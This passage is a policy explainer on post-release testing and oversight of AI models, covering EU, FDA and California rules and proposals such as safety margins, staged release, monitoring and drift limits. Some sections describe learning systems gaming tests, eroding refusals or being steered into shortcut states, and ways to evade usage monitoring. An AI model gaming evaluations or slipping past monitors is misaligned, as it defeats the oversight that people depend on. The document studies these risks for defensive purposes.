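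### High-risk systems that keep learning

A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Before selling such a system, the provider has to put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after sale, it makes an exception for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation.

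Suppose a hiring system adjusts its rankings every month according to which applicants did well in interviews. The provider could describe this process at the start, including how far the rankings may shift and how it will check them for bias. Changes within those limits would not need a new assessment. But the description would not cover the system starting to infer applicants' health from their writing. That change would need a new assessment if it affected whether the system met the Act's requirements or altered the system's intended purpose.

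Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. This monitoring matters because a list of permitted changes is of little use unless somebody checks what actually changed. Both articles are part of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

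### Changes approved in advance by the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve planned changes to medical software in advance. Software that learns from new patients' data may improve every few months, and a full application for each update would take too long. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

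Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer's plan should describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks, individually and together. Suppose a manufacturer has tested software that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays with images from only two brands of scanner, and plans to add a third. It commits to collecting 2,000 new images, keeping the test images separate from those used in training, and releasing the update only if the software finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs with each brand. If the update finds 96% with the new scanner but only 93% with an old one, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants the software to detect pneumonia too, it has to apply again, because the FDA has not reviewed that use.

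The plan works because the software has one purpose and the manufacturer controls each change. It also replaces a vague duty to monitor with a pass mark that the regulator has seen in advance. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer doesn't control most of the changes around it. The precedent therefore seems most useful for changes that a developer makes itself, such as adding memory or raising a token limit, and much less useful for techniques that customers discover.

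### Federal access and California's law

American federal rules focus on the weeks before release. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

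The Anthropic case shows that the government can take a model off the market after release. But it used export controls to do so, and no public rule specifies which discoveries would lead to another withdrawal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Early access is also limited to 30 days, with no matching test period afterwards.

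California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and explain in their framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A customer's better prompt does not modify the model, so it would not require a new report.

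After a model's release, SB 53 still requires its developer to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk. Discovering that a released model has a dangerous capability does not by itself count as an incident if nobody has used that capability. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models, by default every three months.

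Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This can turn a company's promises into legal duties, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Promises made in other documents may not be legally binding. For example, Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so breaking the policy's six-month limit on Risk Reports would not necessarily break the law.

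### Who answers for a customer's tools

Several of these obligations end or pause when a model is released. Early government access is over by then. Google does not have to repeat its full assessment until it has a sufficiently different version, and California does not require a new transparency report until the developer substantially modifies the model. Anthropic's periodic reports, the EU Code's monitoring and updates, and California's incident reports continue after release.

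The continuing duties fall mainly on whoever trained the model. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. A customer who connects the coding assistant to a terminal does no training, so it does not meet this threshold. The original developer keeps its duties under the Code, including the duty to reassess if it learns that such connections have materially changed the risk. SB 53 also applies to companies that train models, so the customer has no duties under it.

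A customer can take on the provider's legal duties by changing what a system is for. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into software for screening job applicants counts as the provider of a high-risk system. Once the postponed rules apply, it will have to do the conformity assessment and the monitoring itself. It will also need a written agreement with component suppliers about the information and help they provide, though the Act exempts most tools released under a free and open-source licence from this requirement. The FDA holds the company that markets a medical device responsible for it, even if another company trained the model inside.

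Most customers who add tools do neither of these things. If a small firm connects a released model to a new open-source tool for managing servers, none of these rules clearly requires the firm, the tool's author or the model's developer to test the combination first. The developer may have to act later under the EU Code, but only after it learns what the combination can do.

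## What could be added to a single test before release?

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to rely less on a single test before release. Some change how a developer acts on the test score, while others gather more evidence once people are using the model.

### Leaving a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities with the best tools, prompts and scaffolds available, and still treat the result as a lower bound. They suggest adding a safety buffer by starting protective measures, such as restricting access, at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. The model may then stay below the dangerous level even if users later improve it somewhat.

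A developer can create a margin by making the test easier to pass. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 12% of its attempts at 11 of 20 tasks, and never at the other nine. Its average success rate is below 7%, but it reaches the threshold because it has passed 55% of the tasks. This rule accounts well for users who make repeated attempts, but not for possible gains on the nine tasks where the model always failed, which is where a new tool might make the biggest difference.

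The developer can also set a warning score below the dangerous one. Suppose it thinks a model would be dangerous if it could complete 60% of a set of tasks, and its new model completes 30%. To choose the margin, it could look at how much people have improved earlier models without retraining them:

| Earlier improvement | Gain in points | Warning score, if 60% is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| METR's extra work on its GPT-4 agent | 8 | 52% |
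| A planning scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA | 14 to 28 | 32% to 46% |
| Writing out the steps, for the original GPT-3 on MultiArith | 36 | 24% |
| Project Naptime's tools for GPT-4 Turbo, one attempt | 69 | None is low enough |

The new model is below the warning score in the first two rows and above it in the third. With a margin as large as the gain in the last row, even a model that scored zero would need protective measures. The outcome therefore depends on which precedent the developer uses, and the developer has little basis for choosing one. The gains also come from different tests, so a point in one row may not mean the same as a point in another.

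Measuring the margin in training computation doesn't solve the problem. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy would cover one technique worth a fivefold increase in training computation, but perhaps not two, depending on how well they combine. Davidson and colleagues want researchers to find out whether the total improvement has a ceiling, which would give developers a basis for choosing a margin.

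A wide margin also restricts many models that would never become dangerous. Davidson and colleagues think developers may need a smaller margin if they watch how people use a model and can step in when its abilities grow.

### Retesting and expiry dates

Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes that evaluators report a "validity horizon", which is how long others should rely on a result, and define what would trigger a new test. The post is about systems whose weights change during use, but the idea also suits models with fixed weights, because the techniques used with them change. An evaluator might write that a result holds for six months and for budgets of up to 50 million tokens, but expires early if somebody publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score on a public benchmark by more than five points.

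Retesting on fixed dates and retesting after specific events would catch different changes. If testers had re-examined GPT-3's arithmetic every six months with the standard method, they would have kept getting about 8%. They needed a rule to test again when researchers published step-by-step prompting. A price cut could also trigger a retest, because it lets customers make more attempts for the same money. Fixed dates are more useful for gradual changes that nobody announces, such as customers getting used to longer runs.

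Developers can't retest a model for every new tool when people publish nearly 500 a day. It would be cheaper to run one public benchmark with each popular new scaffold, and repeat the dangerous-capability tests only if the score jumps. AISI's security tests cost about $3,550 per model, so retesting ten models four times a year would cost $142,000 plus staff time, which a leading developer can easily afford. However, a narrow improvement might not change the benchmark score. Connecting GPT-4 to a chemistry robot gave it a worrying new ability without making it any better at general knowledge or coding.

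Oxford AIGI points out that if a system that learns from experience is tested continuously, the tests become part of that experience, and the system may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Testers can partly avoid this by testing a copy instead of the original. The copy includes the system's notes and weights, but its learning is switched off and it is deleted afterwards.

### Releasing a model in stages

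In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as evidence accumulates. OpenAI did a version of this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing the smallest model in February and the largest in November. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 only to trusted partners could be a first stage if the partners' experience determined who got it next.

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 50,000 uses. A test with 300 trials has a 0.6% chance of revealing this. If the first group of customers uses the model 200,000 times, the behavior has a 98% chance of occurring at least once and would occur four times on average. In 100 million uses after a full release, it would occur about 2,000 times. Releasing the model to one group first therefore gives the developer a good chance of finding the problem after a few cases, provided somebody notices them.

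A longer first stage can also reveal more. A month would have been long enough for XBOW's discovery about GPT-5, which took eight days. It would have been too short for the Jacobian counterexample, which took 40 days, and much too short for Veo 3's mazes or GPT-3's arithmetic.

Trusted partners also differ from the people a developer worries about most. A bank that checks its own software has no reason to invent a cover story to get past the model's refusals. The developer can reduce this problem by including specialists paid to attack the model, as XBOW in effect did when it got early access to GPT-5.5. It can also restrict features instead of restricting who has access. No model completed AISI's simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer could start each account with a token limit below that and raise it later. A limit on each conversation would be weaker,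 because a customer's scaffold could save the agent's notes and continue in a new conversation.

Competition makes long stages unattractive. Every month of limited access costs the developer sales, and gives the chosen partners an advantage over everybody else.

### Watching how people use a model

When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can examine its inputs and outputs. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers use this access to spot risky enhancements and stop them, for example by switching off a feature or limiting how often a customer can call the model.

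Staff cannot read millions of conversations a day, and customers would not want them to. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that finds patterns across conversations without staff reading individual ones. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. A program then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, so analysts see only broad patterns. If thousands of customers began using a model to decipher old letters, a new group would appear, and testers could check how well the model did.

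Developers also investigate suspicious accounts and publish reports on misuse. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign described how the attackers split up the work and where they still needed humans. Testers can build a framework like the attackers' to test the next model, just as OpenAI can now check new models for calculator hacking, so one discovery after release can improve many later tests.

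These methods are weakest when a discovery is new. Clio discards groups of one to protect privacy, so it misses the first person to find a technique. Other discoveries are hard to see in any single conversation, as when the espionage campaign was split into small jobs. An attacker could spread such jobs over several companies' models so that no developer sees the whole plan. The developer may not learn whether an answer worked, because the customer runs the code or experiment elsewhere. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations.

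A system that learns is even harder to monitor. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that developers adjust their monitors using the version they tested before release. As the system's reasoning changes, these monitors may flag things it now does correctly or miss new kinds of failure. They accept that filters will remain useful for features that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language. They also suggest borrowing from medicine, where doctors and patients report suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale. Similar reports about AI systems might reveal harm that happens outside the conversation.

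### Weights that anyone can download

Most of this is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights. People run the model on their own computers, so the developer can't see prompts, limit attempts or close accounts. The developer can still retest the model and find that it has become dangerous, but can't withdraw the copies. Users can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

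The test before release therefore matters more for these models, and the case for a wide margin is stronger. The margin has to cover fine-tuning as well as new tools and scaffolds for as long as anybody keeps a copy. Davidson and colleagues mention access through a programming interface, which the developer can reverse, as an alternative to a full release. A developer that plans to publish weights could offer this access first and wait several months to see what customers discover. It would still have to try fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, because it would learn nothing about that from this stage.

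One advantage of published weights is that outside researchers can keep studying exactly the same model for years, even after the developer has lost interest in it. If they find a dangerous ability, they can at least warn the people who would have to defend against it, such as hospitals or software companies.

### Testing where a learning system can end up

A test at release measures only the starting point of a system that learns from use. Testing every customer's copy after each change would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider that infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They propose that evaluators study trajectories, meaning how a system's capabilities and propensities change as it gains experience.

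Before release, evaluators would let many copies of the system learn in a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates months of use. They could write the sequence of tasks, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would pause learning and run the usual tests of capability and propensity. The aim is to find out which kinds of behavior the system can develop and how likely each one is.

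Suppose evaluators run 200 copies of the coding assistant through three simulated months, and by the end six of them help with attacks that they refused at the start. If the simulated customers resemble real ones, about 3% of ordinary customers might end up with such an assistant. If no copy changed in this way, the evaluators could be 95% confident, under the same assumption, that the rate is below about 1.5%.

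Zhao and colleagues did a small version of this when they ran repeated safety tests on learning agents. A developer that did the same before release could discover a similar decline in safety before any customer did.

Developers can also use the sandbox records to train a monitor for use after release. Each record contains the system's state at one point, the experiences that followed, and its later test results. The monitor learns from these records to predict how a real customer's copy will change. It might warn, for example, that an assistant is likely to cross a capability threshold within two weeks, early enough for the developer to pause it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want it to report how uncertain each forecast is, and to flag experiences that look like an attacker's attempt to steer the system. They cite a 2025 study by Bigelow and colleagues that made a similar forecast for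 learning within one context window.

### Why the forecasts might fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two obstacles from the study of dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change over time. One is chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Suppose the difference between two copies of an assistant doubles every week. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only about ten weeks, because ten doublings multiply a difference by 1,024. Weather forecasts have this problem even though meteorologists understand the equations well, and learning agents are much less well understood.

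The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are states it tends to settle into from different starting points. One assistant might save a note about careful testing, succeed by following it, and save more notes like it. Another might succeed early with a shortcut and fill its notebook with shortcuts. If every simulated customer leads to the careful state, the evaluators will not know that the shortcut state exists. An attacker could look for a sequence of requests that leads to the shortcut state, and the bad behavior might continue long after the attack.

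One pair of diverging copies can demonstrate chaos, and one unusual path can reveal a new attractor, but to rule either out, evaluators would have to know something about every possible state. In ordinary capability tests, too, it is easier to show that a capability exists than to rule it out.

Realistic memories are also hard to produce. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Alex Mallen's argument that developers may be able to make artificial memories as large as real ones, but will struggle to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months. A real notebook might record a decision in March, its consequences in April and a customer's complaint in May. The post suggests testing deployed copies at regular intervals instead, but notes that this would take a lot of resources.

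Pacchiardi and colleagues ask developers to design systems that are easier to evaluate. An update rule could make different copies grow more alike over time rather than diverge chaotically. A system could stop accumulating experience once forecasts become unreliable, or a circuit-breaker could pause or undo learning when a monitor detects something unfamiliar. Rewarding a system for curiosity involves a trade-off, because it helps the system escape from a bad state but makes its path harder to predict. Rewarding it for avoiding surprises has roughly the opposite effect.

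Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that perhaps no general-purpose system can avoid both chaos and multiple attractors, but argue that only experiments can settle this, and recommend starting with the memory systems people already use. Some critics think testing is already hopeless because users can build any agent they like around a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that studying trajectories is part of the solution, since most of those agents learn at least within a session. Others might say that the proposal is just ordinary elicitation and adversarial testing under a new name. The researchers agree that the aim is similar, but say that current tests ignore the experiences a particular copy will have after release.

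That last reply seems right for an agent with months of notes, but less important for a chatbot that starts fresh every time. The paper's larger weakness is that it proposes a method without testing it. Nobody yet knows how many weeks ahead such a monitor could forecast, even for a simple notebook.

### Limits on drift and logs of updates

Oxford AIGI suggests simpler controls that don't require forecasting a system's whole path. One is a drift limit, which would require a deployed system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Suppose a coding assistant refuses 98% of a fixed set of harmful requests at release. The developer could repeat the requests every week and restore an earlier copy if the rate fell below 95%. This would catch the gradual loss of refusals that the post describes, in which a system learns that users who object to a refusal are usually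 legitimate and gives in more often.

Choosing what to measure is difficult. A system could keep refusing a fixed set of test requests while becoming more willing to help with requests outside that set. Measuring how much the weights have changed would cover the whole system, but a small change in weights can affect behavior more than a large one.

Oxford AIGI also wants developers to log what a system learns from use, so that investigators can later work out how its behavior changed. This is easier if the system stores what it learns as text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes readable and limited updates as much safer than opaque and unlimited ones, because people can inspect memories and remove them if the system changes too much. Oxford AIGI notes that a developer can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from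 the weights.

However, a readable log does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch a problem. A person who checked the notes in Zhao and colleagues' experiment one by one would probably have approved them all, so the log would have to be combined with repeated tests of the agent's behavior.

Oxford AIGI also suggests keeping safety behavior in a part of the system that can't learn, and giving regulators a live view of how the system behaves. It hopes researchers will learn to check the internal features that produce refusals. If a model had 50 such features, a program could check them after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. Oxford AIGI says that none of its proposed controls is fully developed, and that current methods for studying a model's internals assume the model stays the same.

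### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies all the time. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access".

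In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of a federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the law would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models, and the government could block releases or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

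Evaluators who stay at a company can keep studying a model after the first tests. With Claude Mythos Preview, for example, they could have studied the worrying behavior during internal use as it happened. They could also ask for a new test when the company's own staff find a better scaffold. They would be less helpful with techniques that customers keep private.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes a column in Axios, gives the length of the waiting period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic currently waits 14 days, according to Stanton. If customers can use the model during the wait, 60 to 90 days, unlike 14, would leave time for discoveries like the Jacobian counterexample to influence whether the model helps build the next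 one.

The strongest criticism concerns the evaluators' independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

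Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate or depend on them financially. Besides METR, it has brought in SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, which would stop a company from picking the most lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should make sure evaluators have enough funding. These measures would answer much of the criticism, but most don't exist yet.

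Access also doesn't guarantee a clear answer. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

Other critics object to the legislation as a whole. AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can indeed afford evaluators and waiting periods more easily than small ones. Amodei argues that voluntary promises are not enough, because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic does too little and calls even its best practices "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that states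 should be free to pass stricter laws, and that companies that follow the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

SE Gyges objects, among other things, that Anthropic can end its evaluators' access whenever it likes. A law preventing this would remove that objection, but until Congress passes one, METR works at Anthropic by the company's invitation.
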